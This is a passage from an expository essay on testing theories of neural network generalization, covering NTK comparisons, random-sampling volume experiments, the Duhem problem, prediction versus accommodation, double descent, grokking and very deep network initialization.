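| Compression: information bottleneck | No answer | No answer | Yes, in the original version |

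The minimum description length account has no row because it assesses the finished network, regardless of how anyone found it.

Several of these answers depend on an added assumption. For example, singular learning theory's answer about training requires SGD to behave roughly like Bayesian sampling. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of the theory expected the posterior probabilities of different regions to strongly influence where SGD goes. An experiment that contradicts the table's answer could therefore refute the assumption without refuting the theory.

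So an experiment can distinguish rival theories only if their predictions share the same added assumptions or researchers test those assumptions separately. The system also has to be rich enough for the theories to make different predictions. In the linear unit with one training example, gradient descent from Gaussian starting points and Bayesian sampling give the same distribution of solutions, so no measurement of the solutions could tell them apart. Neural networks are otherwise good subjects for such tests because, as Simon and colleagues point out, researchers know the exact training rule and can record every weight and gradient.

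### Networks against their own kernels

According to kernel theory, an infinitely wide network has the same test accuracy as regression with its neural tangent kernel. To test whether this also holds for ordinary networks, researchers need to know the kernel's accuracy. Some early tests estimated the kernel from the gradients of finite networks with random weights. This can greatly lower its test accuracy, so a poor score could be due to the estimate rather than the theory. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem with an algorithm that computes the kernel of a convolutional network exactly.

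The experiment compared exact kernels on CIFAR-10 with trained convolutional networks that had 1,024 channels per layer (the number of channels is the network's width). Both used squared error without data augmentation. The table gives test accuracies. Pooling here means averaging each feature over the whole image before the last layer.

| Layers | Network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
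|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a model can classify most of the images correctly without learning any features. That was about 10 points above the best earlier result for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. The kernels also beat the shallowest networks, although the comparison with the three-layer network without pooling is less fair because that network never fitted its training set completely. The deeper networks were more accurate than their kernels, by 5 to 7 points with pooling and by 11 points for the deepest network without it. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theories of the kernel regime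 probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

A defender could reply that the kernel captures most of the accuracy and that the rest is detail. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that "most" is subjective, and that a comparison at one dataset size can reverse at another. They measured how fast the test error falls as the number of training examples n grows. The error often follows a power law,

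error ≈ c n^(−β)

where c is a constant and a larger β means faster improvement.

The experimental design kept as many assumptions as possible the same across the models. The trained network, the kernel computed from the same network before training, and the infinite-width kernel all used the NTK parameterization and the same optimizer settings. All three would agree at infinite width, so any difference between the network and the infinite-width kernel must come from the network's finite width. The main task was to tell dogs from horses. It used a large collection of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10, because measuring β takes far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. The last column of the table follows from β.

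| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network before training | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

Vyas and colleagues then varied the width and learning rate, which a defender of the kernel theory might blame for the disagreement. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels, instead of the usual 64, had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Tripling the learning rate gave an exponent of 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262. All four exponents are well above the kernel's 0.213.

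They also fixed the training set at 4,000 images and kept widening the network. Its test error first fell and then rose toward the kernel's error. Under kernel theory, the network must eventually match its kernel as it widens, but here the match made the network worse. The theorem applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples. Nearly all the networks people train have far more examples than neurons in a layer.

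Defenders have tried to repair the theory in two ways. Some add corrections for finite width, which let the kernel change but keep certain higher-order quantities fixed. Vyas and colleagues found that those quantities also changed significantly. Others replace the initial kernel with one computed from the trained network. This kernel improved as the network trained on more images, but when the number of images used to produce it was fixed, its exponent was still worse than the network's. This repair also leaves the main question open, because it doesn't explain how training produced a better kernel.

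Kernel theory therefore became less convincing as an account of training from scratch, although its theorems still hold. The experiments support feature learning in general, but they don't single out the mean-field equation, since other accounts also let features change. The narrow range of tasks limits this evidence more than the small datasets do, because the network's advantage over the kernel grew with the amount of data. Vyas and colleagues claim only that such cases exist, and on an easier task the difference can disappear. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The average error was 1.69% for the kernel and 1.88% for SGD, so that task could not have revealed the kernel's weakness.

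### Finding a fit by guessing

According to implicit bias accounts, training finds good solutions because gradient descent favors them. The simplicity bias account is that good solutions take up so much of parameter space that almost any method would find them. Researchers can distinguish between the two by training networks without gradients.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used a method they called guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training images correctly, and otherwise draws again. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that parameter settings which generalize well occupy a much larger volume than those which fit the training data but generalize badly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that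 this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the claim that SGD samples from a Bayesian posterior, because a network's initial weights usually come from a uniform or Gaussian distribution. Results from guess and check are therefore evidence about both.

The method is extremely slow because a random guess at the labels of n images in two classes is right with probability 2^(−n), which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and about 1 in 4 billion for 32. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Their network had over 10,000 parameters, enough that it could have fit the training images and still misclassified 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly drawn networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD.

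This comparison depended on matching networks with similar training losses. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that SGD would otherwise do much better, because guess and check mostly finds networks with higher losses. They also tried other gradient-free methods on larger training sets, such as changing one weight at a time. These generalized about as well as SGD, but they search near earlier solutions, so they do not directly measure volume.

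### The Duhem problem

The result seemed to count against implicit bias accounts, which predict that SGD should find better solutions than chance does. But that prediction also assumes that the experiment's conditions were suitable for revealing SGD's bias. If the prediction fails, at least one of the theory and the assumption is false, but the failure doesn't show which. This is the Duhem problem, named after Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment in physics can never test a single hypothesis in isolation.

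In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) argue that the initial weights leave SGD's decision boundary close to the training images. Drawing the weights between −1 and 1 makes them unusually large, which makes the outputs large too. The logistic loss has almost no gradient when outputs are large and correct, so SGD practically stops once it classifies the training images correctly, before it moves the boundary further away.

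One experiment compared SGD with guess and check by training 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initial weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a whole layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged.

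People can use the Duhem problem to protect any theory, since there is always some other assumption to blame. Blaming an assumption was legitimate here because Peleg and Hein could check it without relying on the disputed theory. The initialization they switched to was already standard, so nobody had invented it to rescue SGD. They followed SGD through training and saw it stall when it started from large weights. They also started SGD from networks already fitted to the training images by guess and check, and test accuracy rose in almost every case.

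Matching networks by loss required another doubtful assumption, about how to normalize the loss, since larger weights alone can lower it. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the norms of the weight matrices. With this normalization, randomly drawn networks with similar losses generalized better when they were wider. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the largest slope of the output with respect to the input, and the trend reversed. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

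By that simpler measure, wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but width made almost no difference to randomly drawn networks. Peleg and Hein concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Extra layers lowered the accuracy of random networks, and the accuracy of SGD-trained networks either fell too or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attributed the effect of depth to the architecture.

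These experiments gave evidence against the volume hypothesis, at least for tiny training sets, but also against the idea that the optimizer alone explains generalization. Guess and check used no gradients, yet it achieved about 70% of SGD's improvement over the 50% accuracy expected by chance on two classes.

### A comparison with 10,000 training images

Mingard and colleagues had reached a different conclusion with far more data. They used 10,000 training images of odd and even digits. For each function, they compared the probability that SGD reaches it with its probability under the Bayesian posterior, which corresponds to drawing random weights until they fit the training data. They identified a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions.

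Mingard and colleagues trained a network with SGD a million times and drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. They concluded that the network's bias is mostly present before training, and that the choice of optimizer has only a secondary effect.

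The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. On average, each function made fewer than two errors on the 100 images, and some images were much harder than others. Two methods that tended to mislabel the same images would produce many of the same sets of labels, even if they differed in other ways. SGD also had little time to show a bias that develops slowly, because most runs stopped as soon as a full pass had perfect training accuracy. But when Mingard and colleagues trained for 64 further passes with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, the error was 1.53%, still close to the posterior's.

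Peleg and Hein raised the more serious objection that Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead of drawing random weights for a real network. Drawing them would have been impossible with 10,000 images, but a Gaussian process matches a random network exactly only at infinite width. The network Mingard and colleagues studied had 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, and they cite evidence that the approximation is good at such widths. They also cite a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that sampled finite Bayesian networks more directly and found larger differences from SGD. This is another case of the Duhem problem, because the experiment tests the simplicity bias account together with an assumption about width.

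### Sampling experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work avoids the infinite-width assumption by using methods from physics. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of parameter space each combination of training loss and test performance takes up. Typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well on test data as those trained with SGD. According to the journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), typical networks' advantage was larger in narrower networks.

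Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They tested this with networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, so that volume becomes a count of networks. Guessing was out of the question, since a random guess would label 600 images in ten classes correctly with probability 10^(−600). They used the Wang–Landau algorithm instead, which works as follows:

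1. Keep a running estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.
2. Flip a few weights at random and calculate the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Raise the estimate for the current combination, which makes another visit less likely.

The walk gradually spreads over all the combinations, common and rare, and the estimates converge on the true relative numbers. The longest calculation took 645 hours. Randomly sampling the perfectly fitting networks would almost certainly give the test accuracy that the largest number of them share.

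The table averages their results over three architectures. The first three rows are for handwritten digits and the others for pictures of clothing.

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits | 29.6% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
| 300 digits | 68.6% | 79.6% | 82.0% |
| 600 digits | 75.0% | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| 30 clothing | 32.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| 300 clothing | 61.9% | 71.3% | 75.6% |
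| 600 clothing | 67.0% | 76.0% | 75.7% |

SGD's lead over random sampling fell from about 24 points to 8 on digits and from about 23 to 9 on clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They regard the biases of the optimizer and the architecture as complementary.

The results support a weaker conclusion. Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 images, and between 300 and 600, SGD's lead grew in three of the six comparisons. Leads in percentage points also tend to shrink as every method approaches 100% accuracy. On digits, random sampling made about 1.5 times as many errors as SGD, both with 30 images and with 600. Full-batch gradient descent made 1.7 times as many errors as SGD with 30 images and 2.0 times as many with 600. On clothing, both ratios fell.

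Dataset size also cannot fully explain the earlier disagreement. In their handwritten-digit experiment, Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues still found a clear advantage for SGD. But the network Yang and colleagues used had just 362 parameters, about 1.4 per image, whereas the smallest network in the 2026 study had 75,958. Overparameterization may therefore matter as much as the amount of data, which would fit the finding that narrow networks gain most from random sampling.

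Theory also suggests that the network's shape matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, in which a network is a product of matrices. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the matrices are very wide and holds when there are very many of them. The width result agrees with Peleg and Hein, who found that SGD had an advantage in wide networks. They also found that extra layers made random networks worse, which contrasts with the depth result, although their networks were nonlinear and had at most a few dozen training images.

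Defenders of the volume hypothesis can still argue that random sampling would catch up with the optimizer on training sets of tens of thousands of images. Nobody can check this directly without a more efficient sampling method, because the computation required grows too fast with the size of the training set. The experiments show that the optimizer matters for small training sets, but not how much of a large model's generalization depends on it.

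### Training without gradient noise

In some accounts of implicit bias, such as Keskar and colleagues' explanation of small-batch training, the bias comes from the noise in SGD. In others, such as the maximum-margin theorem, gradient descent is enough to produce it without noise. Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations with full-batch training, which has no such noise.

In *Stochastic training is not necessary for generalization* (2022), Geiping and colleagues trained networks without the noise of SGD and added explicit regularization. Pakman and colleagues describe the resulting performance as comparable to that of SGD. This weakens the claim that networks need noise to generalize. It doesn't show that noise has no effect, because the added regularization may have had the effect that noise normally has.

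Two of the studies above give a more direct comparison because they removed the noise without adding regularization to compensate. When Vyas and colleagues replaced SGD with full-batch gradient descent, the exponent β fell from 0.307 to 0.294. The infinite-width kernel had an exponent of 0.213, so removing the noise eliminated only about a seventh of the network's advantage over it. In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, although many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Their networks had binary weights and used a version of Adam, so the result may not apply to ordinary SGD.

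Mingard and colleagues found that changing the batch size changed how likely a network trained with Adam was to learn particular functions, but that they could compensate by changing the learning rate. This suggests that some apparent effects of noise come from comparing runs with badly matched batch sizes and learning rates, which is again a fault in an added assumption. The information bottleneck's claim about noise had already failed in a test with full-batch training.

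These results come from image classifiers trained on the same examples many times. Language models are often trained on most of their text only once, and a full-batch step for one would require a pass through trillions of tokens. The experiments therefore show that small image networks can generalize without gradient noise, but not whether large language models could.

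## Telling prediction from accommodation

Researchers can often adjust a theory to fit an experiment that went against it. Chemists once held that burning substances give off phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This is accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a result that its builders already knew and used. A prediction is a consequence of the theory that they did not use to build it.

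Adjusting a theory is sometimes legitimate. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) describes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that scientists may add a hypothesis to save a theory if the two together have new testable consequences. Otherwise they have only reconciled the theory with a fact they already knew.

### Why a flexible theory gains little from fitting

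Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A specific theory gives outcome 7 a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. A flexible theory gives every outcome a probability of 0.1. If outcome 7 occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the specific theory by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the theories started equally probable, the specific one now has a probability of 90%. Its supporters took a risk, because any other outcome would have made the odds 9 to 1 against it.

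Suppose the flexible theory has a parameter with ten settings, each of which makes one outcome certain. After the experiment, its supporters choose setting 7 and point out that their theory now gives the result a probability of 1, which is higher than 0.9. But before the experiment they had no reason to prefer that setting to the other nine.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability it gives outcome 7 | Probability after |
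|---|---|---|---|
| Specific theory | 50% | 0.9 | 90% |
| Flexible theory, dial at 7 | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| Flexible theory, other settings | 45% | 0 | 0% |

The result doubles the probability of setting 7 but cuts the probability of the flexible theory as a whole from 50% to 10%. An accommodated result can therefore be good evidence for the value of an adjustable quantity and still be evidence against the theory that contains it. The flexible theory can recover if the same quantity also governs a second experiment. If setting 7 makes the second result certain and the specific theory gives it a probability of only 0.1, the two theories become almost equally probable again.

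Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, proves a related result. Here a "theory" is a set of functions that label inputs 0 or 1. Its falsifiability F is twice the average share of random labels that its best-fitting function gets wrong. With a suitable way of choosing a function from the data, the expected error on new data is at most 1 − F above the lowest expected error of any function in the set. For 100 inputs and the two functions "always 0" and "always 1", the better-fitting one gets about 46% of random labels wrong on average, so F is 0.92 and the excess error is at most 0.08. If the set can fit every labeling, F is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing, as with the classical capacity bounds for large networks.

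### What makes a result novel

The Bayesian calculation does not depend on when a result became known. Popper and Lakatos nevertheless required temporal novelty, meaning that nobody knew the result when the theorist built the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the main difficulty with this requirement, which is that it makes the strength of evidence depend on when people happened to learn a fact. For example, the slow turning of Mercury's orbit fails the temporal test because astronomers knew about it before Einstein explained it with general relativity, even though he did not use it to build the theory.

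Elie Zahar and John Worrall instead proposed use-novelty, by which a result is novel if the theorist did not use it to construct the theory. Critics objected that a theorist's intentions have no bearing on whether a theory is true. Worrall's later version avoids this objection by counting a result as novel if nobody would need it to construct the theory. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern supports the wave theory with this wavelength only if there is independent evidence for the wave theory. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, the single-slit pattern supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

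Timing can still be a useful clue. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person sees 99 irregular coin flips, repeats them and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another announces all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. We would trust only the second person's forecast for the last flip, because the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so this person almost certainly has a reliable method. Worrall replied in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher had found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

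Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger of accommodation is overfitting, where a theory fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against this. One safeguard is the Akaike information criterion, which in their version subtracts the number of adjustable parameters from the log-likelihood of the data. A curve with ten parameters and a log-likelihood of −46 fits better than one with three parameters and a log-likelihood of −50, but it scores −56 against the simpler curve's −53. If we can compare two theories' scores directly, knowing who predicted and who accommodated adds nothing. Otherwise, a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist did not overfit.

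Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. A hypothesis built entirely from the data can pass such a test. When a teacher calculates a class's average score from the list of scores, the result could hardly fit the list and be wrong. But if researchers test 40 unrelated measures of generalization, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 87%. A measure picked from such a search for its correlation has not passed a severe test, even if the correlation looks impressive.

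These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because most of them are ways of detecting hidden flexibility. If we could see every choice a theorist made, we would learn little more from the date of a prediction. In deep learning we usually cannot see them all, because researchers choose the architecture, learning rate, dataset, metric and stopping point, and publish only some of the combinations they tried. The date is therefore more useful here than for a theory with no adjustable parts.

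### Explaining networks with prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar constructed an absurd theory to show that a good fit can be weak evidence for a theory. They rounded all the parameters of trained networks to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count, which used no test labels, tracked test performance in two well-known phenomena. One was double descent, where test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger. The other was grokking, where a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later. They also proposed a mechanism, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data lead training to favor prime-valued weights.

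The real reason is the size of the parameters. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so small parameters never count as prime. In the grokking experiment, most parameters start close to zero and grow later in training, at about the time test accuracy improves. In double descent, the total number of parameters also affects how many are prime.

The theory was built to fit more than one curve, so covering two phenomena does not protect it. It would also fail the invariance check used earlier for sharpness. The network abx computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (7, 1/7), but the rounded parameters include no primes at the first setting and one at the second. A more severe test would compare primes with composite numbers such as 4, 6 and 8. If primes track test performance only because of the size of the parameters, composites should track it too, and primality would add nothing to the explanation.

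Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even an explanation based on parameter size might not be useful outside these experiments. Removing a confounding variable gives a more accurate explanation, but not necessarily a general one.

### Double descent and its earlier history

Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named double descent in 2019. It seemed to conflict with the textbook view that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models become more complex. But Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, traced it back three decades:

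- In 1989, Vallet and colleagues found the same kind of peak in experiments on artificial data. They used linear regression with the smallest weights that fit.
- In 1990, Opper and colleagues derived such a peak using methods from statistical physics.
- In 2000, Duin published curves for real data that closely resembled those of 2019.

The older work often plotted error against the number of training examples n, while Belkin and colleagues plotted it against model size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) calls the two patterns sample-wise and model-wise double descent. They are closely related because the peak in error depends on the ratio of n to the number of features N.

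Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussian values, the label noise has a variance of 1 and the model uses the smallest weights that give the best fit. The noise then adds N/(n − N − 1) to the expected squared error on new data if N is below n − 1, and n/(N − n − 1) if N is above n + 1. For 100 examples, this gives:

| Features N | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
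|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When the number of features N equals the number of training examples n, only one setting of the weights fits the training data exactly, and those weights may have to be huge to match the noise. With more features, many settings fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads the effect of the noise over more weights.

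Whether this theory predicted double descent depends on which account of novelty we use. By the temporal standard, Duin's curves from 2000 can support the 1990 derivation, but the 1989 experiments cannot because they came before it. By Worrall's standard, the 1989 experiments can also support it if the derivation did not need them. The calculation above does not need them, because it has no constant to adjust and puts the peak at N = n whatever the amount of noise. The match is also a fairly severe test, since a wrong theory would be unlikely to put the peak in exactly the right place.

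Belkin and colleagues found double descent outside linear regression, in two-layer neural networks and in random forests, which combine many decision trees. These results came long after 1990, but that alone doesn't make them predictions of a theory of linear regression, which implies nothing about random forests without a further assumption connecting the two. The date is also unclear for neural networks, because *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) notes that Belkin and colleagues themselves cited earlier sightings, including one from 1996.

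A theory designed after 2019 to reproduce the double descent curve gets little credit for reproducing it. It would need to imply something else, such as when the peak disappears. *What causes the test error?* (2020) cites a proof that the best choice of regularization can remove double descent in linear regression. There were precedents for this too. Vallet and colleagues had already found that regularization helps, and Duin had found no peak for the linear support vector machine. A theorist who had never heard of this work could not have used it to design a theory, so a prediction that regularization removes the peak could be use-novel for that theorist without being temporally novel.

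### Grokking and the efficiency of circuits

Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2021 in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. In one common version, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It learns the training examples quickly but gets most other pairs wrong. Much later in training, its test accuracy rises to almost 100%.

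Researchers soon proposed many explanations, including the scale of the initial weights, sudden spikes in the loss and the difficulty of learning good features. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) lists others, such as competition between sparse and dense subnetworks. Researchers already knew the curve when they proposed these explanations, so we cannot determine which is right by checking whether each one reproduces it.

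In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues went further by deriving new effects from their explanation. They proposed that a network contains two kinds of circuit, or internal mechanism: one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly but is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, therefore gradually shifts the network toward the generalizing circuit.

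A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, whereas a generalizing circuit already handles new examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing adds 0.02 units of weight penalty per example, while generalizing adds 30 units however many examples there are. Memorizing then has the smaller penalty below a critical size of 1,500 examples, and generalizing has the smaller penalty above it. Making the penalty ten times as strong multiplies both amounts by ten, so the critical size stays the same. Varma and colleagues tested four consequences of this argument with small transformers.

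| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Memorizing becomes less efficient with more data, but generalizing does not | Confirmed, with large differences between random starts |
| A network that has grokked will lose its test accuracy if it continues training on too few examples ("ungrokking"), with a sharp threshold | Accuracy fell sharply from high to almost zero |
| The strength of weight decay does not affect the final accuracy after ungrokking | The curves for different strengths almost overlapped |
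| Near the critical size, a network may improve late but only partly ("semi-grokking") | At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did so |

Ungrokking supports the explanation more than grokking does. Catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old abilities when they train on new data, is a possible alternative, but it fits the result less well. The researchers only removed examples, and forgetting alone does not imply that there is a sharp threshold or that the threshold doesn't depend on weight decay. They also found similar results on most of the other arithmetic tasks they tried.

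Semi-grokking is weaker evidence. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory did not strictly imply it, because training near the critical size could also have produced a network dominated by one circuit. If partial improvement had a probability of 0.5 under their theory and 0.1 under a rival, observing it would multiply the odds in favor of their theory by 5, compared with 10 if their theory had made it certain. Varma and colleagues also searched for it, using ten random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes.

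One finding fits the theory badly. Networks reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples after ungrokking, but a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000. If only efficiency mattered, the starting weights should make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

### Grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training

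In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues explain the delay differently. The network first fits the training data almost like a kernel method, using its initial features, and only later learns features that suit the task. They studied a quadratic target with D input variables, which a kernel method needs about D² examples to learn, while a network that learns features needs only about D. With 100 inputs, learning features late can therefore produce grokking when there are between roughly 100 and 10,000 training examples.

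Researchers already knew that large initial weights encourage grokking. Kumar and colleagues accommodate this fact, because large initial weights also make training lazier. In their new test, they left the initial weights alone and changed only α, the factor that multiplies the output. Lowering α made grokking disappear, and raising it lengthened the delay. They found this with handwritten digits, a transformer trained on modular addition, and the quadratic target. Earlier experiments had changed laziness and the size of the initial weights together, and this test separates the two.

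They also found grokking on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, while the total size of the weights increased. This contradicts any claim that grokking requires weight decay or shrinking weights. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete for cases without weight decay, and suggested that the implicit bias of gradient descent might also favor efficient circuits. This suggestion could be right, but so far it mainly makes their explanation fit known cases. Researchers could test it by predicting how quickly ungrokking should happen without weight decay, then looking for it.

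The lazy-to-rich account is also incomplete, because Kumar and colleagues do not calculate exactly how much data or training time the transition needs. In one experiment, they replaced the labels with patterns ranked from easiest to hardest for the initial kernel to learn. The network generalized immediately on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th and failed on the 100th. The account implied that grokking should occur in some intermediate range of difficulty, but they located that range by experiment.

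The lazy-to-rich account also doesn't by itself imply ungrokking, which begins with a network that has already learned useful features. Varma and colleagues therefore have the more surprising new effect, while Kumar and colleagues have an intervention that works with and without weight decay. The two explanations may be partly compatible, since weight decay could help push a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports the lazy-to-rich account with a formal analysis of a fast phase followed by a slow one. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

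In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorize an equally large set of random labels. They fitted formulas to both times for primes up to 139. The formulas implied that beyond a prime of about 168, no size of model would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, no tested size showed a delay in every one of the ten random starts. The formulas' fit to the smaller primes is accommodation, but the results at 197 and 199 test a prediction because they were not used in the fit.

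The test was not very severe, however, because a single start without a delay was enough to rule out consistent grokking at a given size. Kumar and colleagues had also argued earlier that grokking disappears when there is enough data, and larger primes give larger datasets. The estimate of 168 was the more specific part of the prediction, but Song and Ye do not treat it as an exact boundary.

### A checklist for claimed predictions

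1. **Free choices.** List everything the researchers could have changed after seeing the result, including the metric, the thresholds and the range of network sizes. Kumar and colleagues, for example, warn that accuracy curves in regression depend on how close an answer must be to count as correct. Then ask which other results the same theory could have fitted.
2. **Date of commitment.** Find the earliest record of the prediction and check whether the result, or a close relative of it, was already known under another name. If the prediction and the result first appeared in the same paper, readers usually have to trust the researchers about the order. Even without a date, a derivation that does not need the result can show use-novelty.
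3. **Rival explanations.** Work out how probable the result would be if the theory were false. This includes dull alternatives, such as parameter size in the prime-number example, as well as other published theories.
4. **Preregistration.** Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend recording hypotheses before running experiments. The record should state the measure, the number of runs and what would count as failure. This matters for successful predictions too, because people who have made a prediction have a reason to want it confirmed. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodated data are for this reason less likely to have been manipulated. Preregistration cannot make a safe prediction risky, but it lets readers see how many attempts a success took.

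## Which theories have made risky predictions that succeeded

Several theoretical predictions about neural networks have succeeded when they could easily have failed. Most came from models of particular situations, so their success does not automatically support any of the five general theories. For each prediction, we need to know what the researchers derived, what they fixed before the experiment, what they measured, how likely the result was even if the theory were wrong, and which theory it supports.

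### Plain networks with 10,000 layers

Before 2018, researchers trained extremely deep image networks only with techniques such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) predicted that plain convolutional networks would also train at great depth if their initial weights met certain conditions.

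These conditions were derived for networks with random weights and infinitely many channels. As a signal passes through such a network, each layer multiplies the differences between positions in the image by a factor χ. The differences fade over a characteristic depth of −1/log χ layers, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9, 99.5 for χ = 0.99 and infinite for χ = 1. The variance of the gradients follows a similar rule on the way back through the network. Over 10,000 layers, a factor of 0.99 per layer would shrink this variance more than 10⁴³-fold, and a factor of 1.01 would enlarge it more than 10⁴³-fold. The calculation gives the initial weight variance at which the factor is exactly 1.

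The same analysis implied that orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of a signal, should speed up training. It also implied that concentrating each filter's initial weights at its center (the "delta-orthogonal" scheme) should also preserve fine spatial detail and so improve test accuracy in very deep networks.

| Task and depth | Initial weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4,000 layers | Gaussian, with the right variance | Accuracy below 60% after 90,000 steps |
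| Digits, 4,000 layers | Orthogonal | Test accuracy of 95% after 10,000 steps |
| CIFAR-10, 2,048 layers | Orthogonal, spread over the filter | Test accuracy of about 70% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 layers | Delta-orthogonal | Test accuracy of 82% |
| Digits, 10,000 layers | Delta-orthogonal | Test accuracy of 99% |

This was a severe test, because almost any other choice of initial weights would have failed at such depths. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks of 10 to 600 layers with many different weight variances, and the boundary between success and failure closely followed the predicted curve. They drew this curve at six times the characteristic depth. The theory determined its shape, but they seem to have chosen the factor of six to match the results.

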